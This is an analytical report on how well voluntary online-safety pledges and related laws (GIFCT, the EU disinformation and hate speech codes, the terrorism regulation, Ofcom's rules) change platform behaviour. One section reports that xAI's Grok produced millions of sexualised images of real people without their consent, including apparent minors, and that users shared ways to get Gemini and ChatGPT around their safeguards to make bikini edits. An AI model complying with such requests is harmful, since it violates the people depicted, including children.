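The disinformation code dates from 2018, and its signatories strengthened it in 2022. It became a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act on 1 July 2025. The Transparency Centre's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* lists 42 signatories, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok. X left in 2023 and is not on the list.

The largest platforms and search engines report on their measures every six months, and other signatories report once a year. The European Commission says that since July 2025 independent auditors have also had to check each year whether the largest services have kept their commitments. Audits are an advance on unchecked reports, but what they can establish depends on what the companies promised.

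Much of the reporting concerns outputs. For each commitment, the form that Meta filled in for the Transparency Centre covers whether the company introduced new measures, which ones, and whether it plans more in the next six months. A company can therefore report a new tool that nobody uses, while a company whose old tool works well might have nothing new to report.

The companies' accounts of the 2024 elections have the same problem. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Meta connected 23 national election authorities and other official bodies to a channel for reporting content. TikTok set up a "Mission Control Centre" for election issues and joined a rapid response system through which platforms and civil society groups shared information. These arrangements may have been useful during a campaign, but judging them would require knowing how many warnings the authorities sent,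 how many were correct, and how quickly the platforms acted.

Meta reported removing over 4.4 million advertisements from Facebook and Instagram in the EU between January and June 2024, including more than 170,000 (about 4%) for breaking its policy on misinformation. These figures exclude ordinary posts. Like Meta's counts of terrorism content, they are a poor measure of harm, and a fall in the next six months could just mean that there were fewer elections.

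The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO, 2024) reviewed the reports of Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok. It said that judging the quality and impact of their work required specialists in several fields, because the code covers such different subjects. It also noted that the code is deliberately flexible so that each service can adapt it. This is sensible because search engines and video apps spread false claims in different ways, but the more each company adapts its measures, the harder those measures are to compare.

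Signatories published their first reports under the code's new legal status in March 2026, covering the second half of 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced signatories' first reports under Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026). These reports may be a useful baseline if companies keep the same definitions in later ones. Finding out whether users see less misinformation would instead require repeated samples of what each platform shows people, checked the same way each time.

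### A narrow test against a broad report

The hate speech code produced a usable record because the Commission measured a few things that outsiders could observe and kept the method much the same for seven rounds. The results showed companies becoming slower, and the Commission had to announce a "slowdown in progress" for a code it had promoted. The disinformation reports cover far more of what platforms do, including work that no quick test could capture, but signatories can complete them every six months without disclosing anything that would reveal a decline.

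Companies can concentrate on whatever a narrow test measures. They answered the testers faster when a round was under way and served trusted flaggers better than ordinary users. Platforms would probably do something similar if fact-checkers reported a few hundred disproved election claims to each of them every year and recorded whether it labelled them. Even so, after three or four elections, the fact-checkers would know whether the platforms were getting better or worse at handling those reports.

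## How much harm passes through companies that stay out or leave?

Nobody has measured what share of all online harm passes through companies outside the pledges, and regular testing covers only the companies that take part. The share is probably large for terrorist content, since the OECD found that only ten of the 50 services extremists use most were also among the 50 most popular. X left the EU's disinformation code in 2023, and NewsGuard later counted appearances of false claims about the 2026 US midterms and found 57% of them on X.

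### How harm escapes a pledge

When a large platform starts removing harmful content, the people who want it may look for it on a service whose owner has made no pledge, an effect economists call displacement.

Voluntary pledges also have a selection problem from the start, because careful companies can join without changing much, while careless ones stay away. This is the reverse of adverse selection in insurance, where the people most likely to claim are the keenest to buy cover.

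Suppose an attack video gets a million views, 300,000 on services that have joined a pledge and 700,000 elsewhere. The members then halve the views on their services. If no viewers move to other services, total views fall by 150,000, or 15%. If 50,000 of those views move to other services, the total falls by only 10%. A report covering only the members would show a 50% fall in both cases. Displacement reduces the pledge's effect in this example, but most of the views were already on services that had not joined.

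Recruiting careless companies may not reduce the harm that passes through them, because if joining is easy, a weak performer can benefit from the other members' good reputation without changing much.

### Who belongs to GIFCT

GIFCT, the companies' joint body for countering terrorist content, grew from four founders in 2017 to 19 members by November 2022 (GIFCT, 2022), 27 at the end of 2023 (GIFCT, 2024), 33 a year later (GIFCT, 2025) and 44 in November 2026 (GIFCT, 2026). TikTok, Snap, Roblox, Anthropic, GitHub, SoundCloud and 4D Hype joined in 2025, while X left.

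These totals overstate how many independent companies take part. Facebook, Instagram and their owner Meta all appear on the list, as do Microsoft and its subsidiaries LinkedIn and GitHub.

GIFCT's Independent Advisory Committee (2025) described the adverse selection problem in the *Annual Report 2024 and Forward Plan for 2025*. It wrote that many members were subsidiaries and that there was little evidence of terrorist content on the new members' platforms. It accepted that many higher-risk platforms might not want to join. TikTok, Roblox and Snap joined after that assessment, and they matter more than the earlier new members because they are large and have young users.

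GIFCT's *Membership* sets out six criteria for joining:

| What a company needs | What GIFCT looks for |
|---|---|
| A public ban on terrorist or violent extremist activity | An explicit written policy |
| The ability to handle users' reports and appeals | An explanation of how users can report content and appeal |
| A desire to explore technical solutions | A description of its automated tools, or an interest in GIFCT's |
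| Regular public transparency reports | Numbers of takedowns "in general" |
| A public commitment to human rights | A policy that refers to the UN's principles for business |
| Support for civil society groups that challenge extremism | An account of how it seeks to work with them |

Most of the criteria concern paperwork. None sets a time limit for removing an attack video, and a company can meet the third by expressing an interest in the hash database without ever using it. The transparency reports don't have to include a separate figure for terrorist content.

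Still, the criteria have led to some changes. GIFCT reports that three platforms in its membership programme in 2025 published a transparency report for the first time, and six made a public commitment to human rights. These are only outputs, but the three platforms probably published their reports at least partly because GIFCT requires one for membership.

GIFCT can recruit companies that had stayed out, but they may not use its hash database after joining. After the Buffalo attack in 2022, footage spread widely on sites outside GIFCT. New Public's *The terrorism database big platforms rely on* singled out one of them, the video host Streamable, as having apparently played a significant role. Streamable joined GIFCT two years later, but at the end of 2024 it was not among the 24 members that GIFCT named as using the hash database or connecting to it. That list may be incomplete, and Streamable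 may have connected since.

### Borrowing a good name

GIFCT tells prospective members that joining enhances "a company's credibility with policymakers, users, and civil society". TikTok (2025) treated membership as a credential in its announcement, saying that membership "recognises years of TikTok's consistent efforts". The company had already taken part in GIFCT's working groups, which supports that claim but also suggests that much of the work came before membership.

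Membership is a weaker credential if a company can keep it regardless of what it does. New Public worried that membership gave companies a "convenient excuse", since GIFCT could not enforce removal and had no standard for how quickly it should happen.

In its *Human Rights Assessment* (2021), the consultancy BSR recommended that GIFCT create a process for expelling members on five grounds, including persistent misuse of the hash database, failure to keep meeting the entry criteria and a change of ownership that posed a material threat. Companies would get strikes and a chance to improve before the Operating Board made the final decision. GIFCT does not appear to have expelled any members.

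X would have been the hardest test of such a process. While X was still on the board, other members thought its presence undermined the group because of Hamas content on the platform, according to a Sunday Times report relayed by BusinessWorld's *Anti-terror tech group worried Musk’s X membership threatens its credibility*. X had also reportedly failed to pay its full contribution (Businessworld, *Tech industry group concerned over extremist content on X*). X gave up its board seat and then left altogether in 2025. GIFCT said it left "to focus on its internal trust and safety efforts".

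Under BSR's proposal, Meta, Microsoft and YouTube would have had to judge X, a fellow founder that sat on the board with them. Expulsion also leaves users less protected, because only members can use GIFCT's hash database. X had used the database poorly, leaving unedited copies of the Christchurch video online, but outside GIFCT it can't use it at all.

BSR also suggested a way to admit weaker companies without fully vouching for them. New members would spend a year as observers, and some could then become associates, able to use the shared hashes but not add to them. This seems better than either a strict entry test or no test. Small services may be badly exposed to terrorist content and have nobody to write a transparency report. GIFCT's Independent Advisory Committee has planned to advise on criteria that lower-capacity companies could meet.

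Several services that matter for terrorist content remain outside GIFCT, including X. Telegram had not joined by the end of 2025. In September 2026, GIFCT's *Membership* list omitted the message board 4chan and the lightly moderated video sites BitChute and Odysee. The list did include the file-sharing services MEGA and JustPaste.it, so GIFCT has reached some of the smaller services that extremists have used.

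### What happened when Twitter left the EU code

Twitter agreed to the EU's strengthened disinformation code in 2022, before Elon Musk bought the company. In February 2023, it was the only major platform to file an incomplete report. The report lacked data and contained no commitment to empower fact-checkers, according to Time's *Twitter Withdraws From EU Disinformation Code, Commissioner Says*. Twitter left the code that May.

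Leaving released Twitter from the code's promises and from regular reporting on how it was keeping them. Losing the reports probably mattered little, since they reveal so little. But Twitter's incomplete report did at least alert the Commission that something was wrong, and a company that has left no longer has to file a report.

In September 2023 the EU's digital chief named X as the platform with the most falsehoods. Two days later Musk confirmed that X had dismissed a global team working on election disinformation, as Politico's *Musk ousts X team curbing election disinformation* reported. The ranking came from a pilot study with no earlier round to compare it with, so it can't show whether falsehoods on X increased after the exit. The change of ownership explains the whole sequence better than the exit does, partly because the weak report came before the exit.

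X's choices only partly fit the theory of adverse selection. Nine months after leaving the EU code, it signed the AI elections accord, which had no fixed reporting form or agreed measure of progress. X seems to have chosen the pledge that was less likely to expose it. But it also stayed in the hate speech code, where outsiders test its performance.

X was still bound by EU law after it left the code. In December 2025 the Commission fined it €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly over its advertising archive and researchers' access to its data, two subjects the code also covers.

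### What moved Telegram

The messaging app Telegram stayed out of the main child safety schemes for years. It said it removed abuse material with its own systems, but it did not work with the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity.

In August 2024 French police arrested Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov. Prosecutors brought preliminary charges that included complicity in distributing child sexual abuse material and refusal to cooperate with the authorities. Durov rejected the accusations. In September Telegram announced that it would give authorities the phone numbers and IP addresses of users who broke its rules, in response to valid legal requests. In December it joined the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF).

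Telegram had turned down these schemes for years, then joined the IWF's within four months of its founder facing criminal charges. The timing makes the arrest by far the most likely cause, so Telegram's change of course is good evidence that the prosecution worked. The IWF's scheme gave the company a ready-made way to respond.

There is some evidence of changed behaviour as well as new membership. Telegram's own figures, reported by 404 Media in January 2025, show that it met 14 US requests for user data in the first nine months of 2024, affecting 108 users. The total for the whole year was 900 requests, affecting 2,253 users. The requests covered all kinds of crime, so the increase shows greater cooperation with the police rather than better detection of child abuse.

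Joining the IWF gave Telegram access to hashes for checking the public parts of its service, but did not settle what happens in private chats. Membership may not lead to prompt action, since Discord had belonged to the IWF for about two years before it began blocking web addresses known to host abuse material. Telegram also remained slow to answer regulators. In February 2025 eSafety fined it almost A$1 million for replying about 160 days late to questions on terrorist and child abuse material.

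### Grok and the pledges xAI had not signed

Around the start of 2026, users of X began asking Grok, the AI tool made by Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs or put them in bikinis. CCDH estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The total includes every realistic sexualised image, so some of the adults shown may have consented or may not be real people.

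xAI was absent from the pledges that were most relevant. It was not among the ten developers named as signatories of Safety by Design, which covers child abuse images, or the eight companies that signed the 2024 principles on intimate images. It had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, but those concern severe risks from the most capable models.

X had endorsed the five governments' child protection principles in 2020, when it was called Twitter, and xAI bought it in March 2025. The images came from a tool developed by xAI, which had signed nothing on the subject, and they appeared on X. X's endorsement did not stop it from offering the tool.

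Within days, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January, and the European Commission followed two weeks later. X first limited image generation to paying users, then said it would stop Grok from editing photos to show real people in revealing clothes.

After those restrictions, Reuters reporters tested Grok by uploading photos of themselves and colleagues and asking for sexualised versions, often telling Grok that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests.

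OpenAI, Google and Meta had all signed Safety by Design, so the signatories' tools did far better in this test. But that pledge is about children, and the photos were of adults. Of the three, only Meta was on the list for the 2024 principles on intimate images, while OpenAI had made a separate promise to the White House about nude images in training data. Google's tool also refused, although Google was not on the 2024 list. The companies may have signed Safety by Design because they were already more careful.

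Google's and OpenAI's safeguards were not reliable either. In December 2025 WIRED reported that users were sharing instructions for getting Gemini and ChatGPT to turn photos of clothed women into bikini images. In its own limited tests, WIRED was able to produce such images with basic prompts. Grok was still very different, especially in scale, because anyone on X could request such an image in a public reply and have it appear under the victim's own post.

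### Does removal just move the harm?

Most research on displacement concerns hate speech and extremist communities. In *You Can't Stay Here* (2017), Chandrasekharan and colleagues studied Reddit's 2015 ban on two hateful forums. Many of their users left Reddit, and those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%. The Reddit forums they moved to did not become noticeably more hateful. The researchers could not tell what the people who left did elsewhere.

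*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) followed two Reddit communities, one of Donald Trump's supporters and one of "incels", to websites of their own. Posts, active users and newcomers all fell after the move, but the Trump supporters who moved showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation than before. In *Understanding the Effect of Deplatforming on Social Networks* (2021), Ali and colleagues found that people suspended from Twitter or Reddit who joined Gab, a lightly moderated network, posted more often and more toxically there, though to a smaller potential audience.

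*Disrupting Hate* (2023), by Meta researchers Thomas and Wahedi, studied the audiences of six hate organisations after Facebook removed the organisations' leading accounts. On average, those audiences then saw and produced less hateful content on Facebook. Meta has an interest in that result, and some of the audience could have found the same content elsewhere.

Together with VOX-Pol's finding that moderation of the Charlie Kirk footage did not drive people to gore sites, this research suggests that total exposure usually falls. Smaller sites are harder to find, and many casual viewers don't bother to look. In the earlier example, 50,000 of the 150,000 lost views moved elsewhere. The evidence fits partial displacement like this much better than a full transfer, though the proportion surely varies.

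However, total exposure is an incomplete measure of harm from terrorist content. The Buffalo attacker was one of very few viewers of the Christchurch video who went on to copy the attack, and a smaller, angrier community might produce more people like him even while the general public sees much less. None of these studies followed enough people for long enough to find out. They also provide little evidence about child sexual abuse material, because offenders who trade it already prefer private groups, and those who move when a large platform starts scanning may be the ones police most need to find.

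## Does the law achieve what pledges do not?

Companies, including those that never signed a pledge, nearly always obey a specific legal order to remove something. But the evidence that laws reduce harm is no better than the evidence that pledges do, and regulators have often taken years to penalise a company that resists.

### The one-hour rule for terrorist content

In March 2018 the European Commission recommended that companies remove terrorist content within an hour of it being flagged, according to techyes' *The European Commission wants Facebook, Google to remove terrorist content*. The EU made a version of this advice binding in 2021. Under its regulation on terrorist content, which has applied since June 2022, an authority in any member state can order a hosting company to take content down or block it throughout the EU within an hour. The company can challenge the order in court,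 but risks a fine if it ignores it.

Authorities can also send a referral, which asks a company to remove something without obliging it to. They send both orders and referrals through Europol's PERCI platform. Between July 2023 and October 2026, member states issued more than 3,400 orders and almost 190,000 referrals, according to a Commission evaluation described in The Brussels Times' *EU enforces 3,400 orders to remove terrorist content in crackdown on extremism* (2026). About 98% of the requests were therefore still voluntary. As of April 2025, companies had removed the content after 92% of orders, but this figure doesn't show how often they met the one-hour deadline.

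Germany's figures allow a closer comparison. They come from the European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2024), the regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Publication of Transparency Report 2025 on addressing terrorist content online* (2026), and heise online's *Federal Criminal Police Office* (2026).

| German federal police | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Share carried out, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
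| Referrals | 7,240 | 17,045 | 29,792 | More than 90% |
| Removal orders | 249 | 482 | 245 | 99.2% |

The police usually send a referral first and an order only if the company does nothing. Many orders therefore concern content that a company left up after a request, yet companies carried out all but 0.8% of them. This is good evidence that a legal order achieves more than a request, although the two rates aren't fully comparable because referrals also cover crimes other than terrorism.

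Orders fell by half in 2025, which the Bundesnetzagentur attributed to companies removing more of the content after a referral. The European Commission had also heard that companies responded more readily to referrals once the regulation applied, though it gave no figures. A company that expects an order to follow has little reason to refuse a referral, so the figures for voluntary removals may include part of the law's effect.

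The regulation also applies to companies that have not joined the pledges. Most of Germany's 249 orders in 2023 went to Telegram, which had not joined GIFCT, and German police now say that even Telegram complies.

Penalties have been rare. The Dutch authority issued about 330 orders in 2024 and 2025, roughly a fifth of the EU total, and imposed no fines because companies met the deadline almost every time, according to WODC's *Evaluation of Implementation Act on the Regulation on Terrorist Content Online* (2026). The Bundesnetzagentur didn't need to start fine proceedings over an ignored order in 2025, but it did open a case against one German host for doing too little about terrorist content in general. That host received 24 of the 28 orders that other countries sent to Germany that year.

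Some governments were slower to comply than the companies. In January 2023 the Commission began proceedings against 22 member states, mainly because they had not named an authority to issue removal orders. Ireland's police issued one order in 2025, as the Irish Examiner's *Gardaí issued first removal order under EU terrorist content regulation* reported.

None of this shows that people see less terrorist content. The Dutch evaluators found it plausible that the law had made some material less visible, but nobody had measured how much there was beforehand. Staff search for it by hand, and about three-quarters of what they flag never leads to an order, because it doesn't clearly meet the legal definition or is already gone. They must also check with the police before each order to avoid disrupting an investigation. The one-hour deadline starts only after these steps, so a video can stay up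 for much longer than an hour even if the company obeys the law.

### BitChute after the Buffalo attack

The video site BitChute carried footage of the Buffalo attack in May 2022. It was based in the UK, where Ofcom already had legal powers over video-sharing platforms. Soon after the attack, Ofcom met the platforms it regulated and told BitChute that its safety measures might not be protecting users. Only people with an account could report a video, and the moderation team was small and worked limited hours.

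Ofcom (2023) announced the results in October 2023, 17 months after the attack. BitChute had opened its reporting tool to everyone, and was tripling its number of moderators and extending their coverage to 24 hours a day. During the same period it joined Tech Against Terrorism and GIFCT, though GIFCT no longer listed it as a member by September 2026.

These changes addressed the faults Ofcom had named, and Ofcom got them without a fine or a formal finding. Verification was much weaker, because Ofcom planned to judge whether users were safer from figures BitChute itself was collecting on how many reports it received and how quickly it answered them. Ofcom's announcement included no results. Ofcom also knew of reports that material inciting violence and hatred was still easy to find on the site, but the presence of such material did not by itself break the rules.

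### What happened to companies that resisted

BitChute cooperated, but X fought the Australian regulator eSafety for more than three years over a set of questions. In February 2023, when X was still called Twitter, eSafety ordered it to explain how it dealt with child sexual abuse. eSafety gave Google a formal warning for its poor answers, but considered Twitter's failure more serious and in October issued a penalty notice for A$610,500, which X did not pay.

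X argued in court that it didn't have to answer because Twitter had stopped being a company when the two merged. It lost in October 2024 and again on appeal in July 2025. In May 2026 it admitted breaking the law and agreed to a penalty of A$650,000, close to the maximum of A$687,500, according to AAP's *X Corp fined 650k over child abuse notice failure*. TheLawyerMag's *Federal Court makes Elon Musk’s X pay $750k* (2026) reported that the court also ordered X to pay A$100,000 towards eSafety's costs.

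The penalty is small for a company that Musk bought for US$44 billion. It was also for poor answers to questions about what Twitter had been doing up to January 2023, not for failing to protect children. The rulings may matter more than the penalty, because they make it harder for another company to escape a notice by merging.

The EU's Digital Services Act allows much larger fines. The cases in the table come from Bellissens (2026), *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*; Stan (2026), *AliExpress fine*; and two Brussels Times articles (2026), *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* and *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures*.

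| Company | Subject of the case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| X | Misleading verification badges, advertising archive, researchers' access to data | €120 million fine, December 2025 |
| AliExpress | Counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products | €550 million fine, July 2026 |
| Temu | Illegal products | €200 million fine; Commission accepted its action plan in October 2026 |
| Meta | Tools for reporting illegal content and appealing against moderation | Binding commitments in November 2026, no fine |

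None of these fines was for leaving up hate speech, terrorist content or child abuse material. The Meta case comes closest to the subject of the pledges. Facebook and Instagram users needed 11 to 20 clicks to report illegal content, and Meta must now cut that to two. It must also separate these reports from complaints about breaches of its own rules. That might help the groups that test the EU's hate speech code, since platforms said in the 2025 round that many reports had come through the wrong channel.

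The Commission opened its case against Meta in April 2024, and Meta has until the end of March 2027, almost three years later, to introduce a simpler form that the law already required. EU DisinfoLab's *Your report is important to us* describes platforms' lengthy reporting procedures as a way to discourage complaints despite the Act. The case against X took nearly two years from opening to fine.

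Outsiders can also find the enforcement of a law as hard to check as a pledge. The Commission did not publish its decision on X. A committee of the US House of Representatives released it, as Fabbri (2026) points out in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*.

### Crisis plans as a legal duty

Companies and governments created their crisis protocols voluntarily after the Christchurch attack. Seven years later, in June 2026, the UK brought the idea into its regulation. Ofcom's *Stopping illegal content going viral in a crisis* (2026) announced that platforms should have a protocol for sudden surges of illegal content, such as those during livestreamed terrorist attacks or the riots after the 2024 Southport murders. The protocol should include signs that a crisis is beginning and a way to escalate it to senior staff. Some services should also give the police a dedicated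 channel for reaching them.

The measure is part of Ofcom's codes of practice, which a company doesn't have to follow if it meets its legal duties in another way, as the European Audiovisual Observatory explains. But a service that does nothing may now face action from the regulator, whereas ignoring GIFCT's protocol risked only its reputation. The measure can also cover companies that never joined GIFCT.

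Ofcom's *Draft amendments to the Protection of Children Code of Practice* is worded almost as loosely as a pledge. It lets the company decide whether a crisis is under way and then expects it to act "as soon as reasonably practicable". A delay like GIFCT's after the Buffalo attack might not breach this standard. The measure guarantees that a plan exists, which is an output rather than an outcome. Whether companies will stop copies of attack footage sooner depends on what Ofcom asks them after the next attack.

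Ofcom also took longer than the voluntary efforts had. It began work on the measure in October 2024, consulted in June 2025 and decided a year later. GIFCT and the EU were rehearsing their protocols within six months of the Christchurch attacks.

### Where the law has made little visible difference

The 2025 test showed no sign of a jump in removals after the hate speech code became part of the Digital Services Act framework. This suggests that a legal connection alone is not enough to improve results, but the test used a new method, which makes comparison with earlier rounds unreliable.

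One possible reason is that connecting the code to the law changed little. Signing is still voluntary, and no company has to reach a particular removal rate. The one-hour rule puts a very different kind of pressure on a company, which must remove a specific item by a deadline or face a penalty.

Australia's notices have a similar limit, because they oblige companies only to describe their practices. A company can comply fully by reporting that it does nothing. Three years after eSafety began demanding answers, Google, Apple and others still had large gaps in their detection of child abuse. This is evidence against compelled disclosure as a cure, but it shows little about what a duty to detect abuse would achieve. The UK will offer better evidence on that. In *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online*, Ofcom (2026) told sites and apps in November to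 introduce stronger measures against such material.

### Do legal penalties make companies remove too much?

A law that fines companies for leaving up illegal posts, but not for deleting legal ones, gives them a reason to delete both. Germany's network enforcement law, the NetzDG, was an early test of such a law. From January 2018 it required large platforms to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint or risk fines of up to €50 million. Within days Twitter had blocked the satirical magazine *Titanic* over a parody of a far-right politician.

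The companies left up most of what people reported, however. In their first reports under the law, for the first half of 2018, Twitter said it had removed about 11%, Facebook 21% and YouTube 27%. Facebook's rate was far higher in the EU's hate speech test later that year, probably because ordinary complaints included many more posts that were merely unpleasant.

Low removal rates rule out the worst prediction, but they aren't evidence that the deleted posts were illegal. The companies decided that themselves, and no court saw most of the posts. Facebook's figure is also based on only 1,704 reported items, compared with more than 200,000 for YouTube, because Facebook's reporting form was hard to find. Germany later fined Facebook €2 million for reporting too few of the complaints it received.

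There is little evidence on mistakes under the EU's terrorism regulation, and what there is is a little worrying. The Dutch evaluators saw no sign of systematic over-removal, but nobody had objected to a Dutch order, so no court had reviewed one. In Germany, people objected to six orders in 2025, and all six objections succeeded. Those may have been the six clearest mistakes, and there may have been others that nobody contested, because people might not want to write to the same police who labelled their post terrorist.

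FRA, the EU's agency for fundamental rights, found no court challenge to an order anywhere in the EU up to the end of 2024. It also found that moderation by authorities and platforms can disproportionately affect Muslims and Arabic speakers, while far-right content often gets less scrutiny.

The right to go to court applies to orders, and the regulation has no specific rules on referrals. When a company removes a post after a referral, it applies its own rules, and the user has to argue with the company. Some interviewees in the Dutch evaluation opposed referrals for this reason, while others wanted the Netherlands to start using them because they are quicker. Because referrals far outnumber orders, the law's safeguards cover only a small part of what authorities ask companies to remove.

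### Are pledges a way to avoid the law, or to prepare for it?

A stronger version of Gorwa's point about the threat of legislation is that pledges work only because of that threat. On this view, companies improve either in the hope of making a law unnecessary or to prepare for one they expect. The order of events gives some idea of how far this is true.

| Conduct | Pledge | Law or regulation |
|---|---|---|
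| Hate speech | EU code, May 2016 | NetzDG passed in June 2017; Digital Services Act in force from November 2022 |
| Terrorist content | GIFCT, 2017; Christchurch Call, May 2019 | EU regulation proposed in 2018, adopted in 2021 |
| Child abuse material | Voluntary Principles, March 2020 | Australian legal notices from August 2022; stronger UK rules, November 2026 |
| Crisis response | Protocols, from 2019 | Ofcom's code measure, June 2026 |

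If companies were trying to avoid a law, they should have worked hardest while governments were deciding whether to pass one. The early hate speech results fit this well, because removals doubled while the NetzDG was still a proposal. But reviews became much slower between 2019 and 2022, even though the EU was negotiating the Digital Services Act for part of that time. Companies may have concluded by then that the Act would pass whatever they did. The code also didn't prevent a law in Germany, which passed the NetzDG 13 months after the companies signed the code.

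The European Commission proposed the EU's terrorism regulation the year before the Christchurch attack, so the Christchurch Call can't have been an attempt to pre-empt it. Companies that signed in 2019 more plausibly did so to prepare for the regulation. But the attack had just embarrassed Facebook in particular, and that was reason enough for it to sign.

Companies' endorsements of the child protection principles in 2020 look more like a gesture that required little of them than preparation for regulation. A company preparing for regulation should have closed its obvious gaps before eSafety's first legal notices arrived two years later, but several, including Microsoft, had not. Most of the documented improvements came only after eSafety issued notices.

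Unlike most companies, BitChute and Telegram joined voluntary schemes after an authority had used its legal powers or begun to do so. Companies like these joined as part of their response to the law.

Some changes also seem to have happened without a law prompting them. GIFCT became a separate organisation in response to Christchurch and the Call, though no statute required it. Governments also have reasons to legislate other than signatories breaking their word. The European Commission wrote that voluntary measures had reduced the amount of terrorist content but that too few companies had adopted them, a problem that better behaviour by the signatories couldn't have solved.

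The European Commission (2026) is pursuing both law and voluntary cooperation. In February 2026 it said it would consider revising the terrorism regulation, and in the same list of plans it promised to strengthen voluntary cooperation through the EU Internet Forum.

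## Which features of a pledge predict changed behaviour?

The EU's hate speech code has the best evidence of changed behaviour. It combined a specific promise, outside testing and a credible threat of law, and no other online pledge fully had all three. Research on voluntary programmes in other industries, where the data are much better, also suggests that companies need outside pressure to change their behaviour, but it supports outside audits less than one might expect.

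### Seven features, seven pledges

These features seem the most likely to matter:

- a specific act that an outsider can observe
- measurement by someone other than the signatory
- publication that no signatory can block
- a standing organisation with staff and money
- membership that covers the services where the harm travels
- a cost to leaving
- a legal backstop, meaning a law that penalises the conduct or a credible threat of one

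The table scores only what each pledge itself provides, except in the column on law. It doesn't count regulators' questions or tests that outsiders ran on their own initiative.

| Pledge | Observable act | Outside measurement | Publication | Staff and money | Covers the harm | Cost to leaving | Legal backstop | Evidence of changed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU hate speech code | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Good |
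| Lantern | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Some |
| GIFCT | Partly | No | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Some |
| Christchurch Call | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | No | No | Partly | Little |
| EU disinformation code | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Little |
| AI elections accord | Partly | No | No | No | No | No | No | Little |
| Child protection principles | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Little |

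The scores are judgement calls, for these reasons:

- EU hate speech code: civil society groups test a 24-hour target and the Commission publishes the results, but it called off two rounds during talks with the companies. The large platforms belong, fringe sites don't, and leaving carries no set penalty. Removals rose from 28% to 72% in two years, under threat of legislation, before falling back.
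- Lantern: members agree to share leads, but outsiders see only combined totals. The Tech Coalition reviews each member's compliance, and a company that leaves loses the leads. US law requires companies to report abuse but not to look for it. In one trial, a platform acted on most of the usernames it received.
- GIFCT: the entry rules are checkable but mostly concern paperwork, and nobody outside measures whether members use the hash database, which they lose if they leave. Some small services have joined. EU law penalises companies that ignore removal orders. Three companies in its membership programme published their first transparency reports in 2025.
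- Christchurch Call: outsiders can check some of the promises. The advisory network assessed ten signatories, but its detailed reports stayed unpublished. The Call has staff and funding, few of the services extremists use most, and no penalty for leaving. The same EU law applies. Facebook restricted livestreaming in the month of the launch.
- EU disinformation code: firm promises sit beside flexible ones, and companies write most of the reports, though auditors now check the largest services. The Commission oversees the code, and the Digital Services Act covers part of the same conduct. X left and faced no penalty for leaving. Most of the reporting concerns outputs.
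- AI elections accord: outsiders can check whether images carry labels, but the companies set up no test, organisation or penalty. Midjourney and xAI stayed out. A few signatories began labelling images in 2024.
- Child protection principles: companies "seek to" act, and WeProtect promotes the principles without checking them. Many large companies have endorsed them and could withdraw freely. The law on reporting is the same as for Lantern. Most of the documented improvements followed eSafety's legal notices.

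The pledge with the most features also has the best evidence, partly because outside testing counts as a feature and also produced the evidence in the last column. Companies may have changed just as much under a pledge that nobody tested.

### Features that make behaviour visible

A specific promise lets outsiders check whether a company kept it. The best example is the hate speech code's 24-hour target, since anyone who reports a post can time the reply. But precise wording doesn't ensure that a company will keep its promise. The clearest example is X, which left unedited copies of the Christchurch video online despite its firm promise to remove such footage.

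The best evidence that outside measurement changes behaviour comes from an unofficial test in 2021 that companies weren't expecting. They reviewed hate speech reports more slowly than in the official test that had just ended, so they had apparently made an extra effort for the official one. Even with official testing, though, reviews became much slower between 2019 and 2022.

Publication can make companies act very quickly. When researchers asked X for comment, it removed 12 attack videos that it had earlier decided to leave up, presumably because it didn't want to defend them in public. The Brennan Center's published tests of AI image generators had much less effect. When the centre repeated them, only one of the six companies had improved significantly.

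### Features that put pressure on companies

A standing organisation can keep a pledge going after the leaders who announced it have moved on. GIFCT can alert its members within hours of an attack because it keeps operating between attacks. The AI elections accord had no organisation of its own, and the companies let it lapse. But staff who need the signatories' goodwill may end up protecting them. The Christchurch Call's paid staff discouraged its advisory network from publishing critical reports.

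Wider membership helps most when a new member can see activity that the others can't. For instance, leads that Meta shared through Lantern helped the payment company Block find accounts linked to suspected trade in child abuse material. Coverage limits how much harm a pledge could affect, but joining doesn't ensure that a company changes its behaviour. X, for example, belonged to GIFCT for years without using its hashes properly.

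There is very little evidence on whether pledges change behaviour more when companies have a lot to lose by leaving. GIFCT is the closest to a supporting case. Its members would lose the hash database if they left, and most have stayed, although X left. Having a lot to lose by leaving can also put companies off joining, according to *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013), a review of research on voluntary environmental programmes. Companies may fear that the sponsor will tighten the rules once leaving has become difficult.

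Telegram is the strongest evidence that a legal backstop changes behaviour, since it joined the Internet Watch Foundation only after its founder's arrest. The hate speech code is the main evidence against this, because companies' reviews slowed while the EU was negotiating the Digital Services Act. A general law still years away probably puts less pressure on a company than criminal charges against its founder.

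### Why a company would join and do the work

Potoski and Prakash treat a voluntary programme as a club. Members of a golf club can share the course without using it up, and the club can keep everyone else out. Economists call something with both properties a club good. In a voluntary programme the club good is a reputation, which all members, and only members, can claim by advertising their membership. Members earn it mainly by doing what the programme requires, which benefits the public.

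The reputation a company gains by joining a pledge is worth something only if outsiders believe members behave better than other companies. Their belief depends on how strict the standards are and on what stops members from ignoring them. Potoski and Prakash identify three safeguards, which they call swords: outside audits, disclosure of information, and sanctions.

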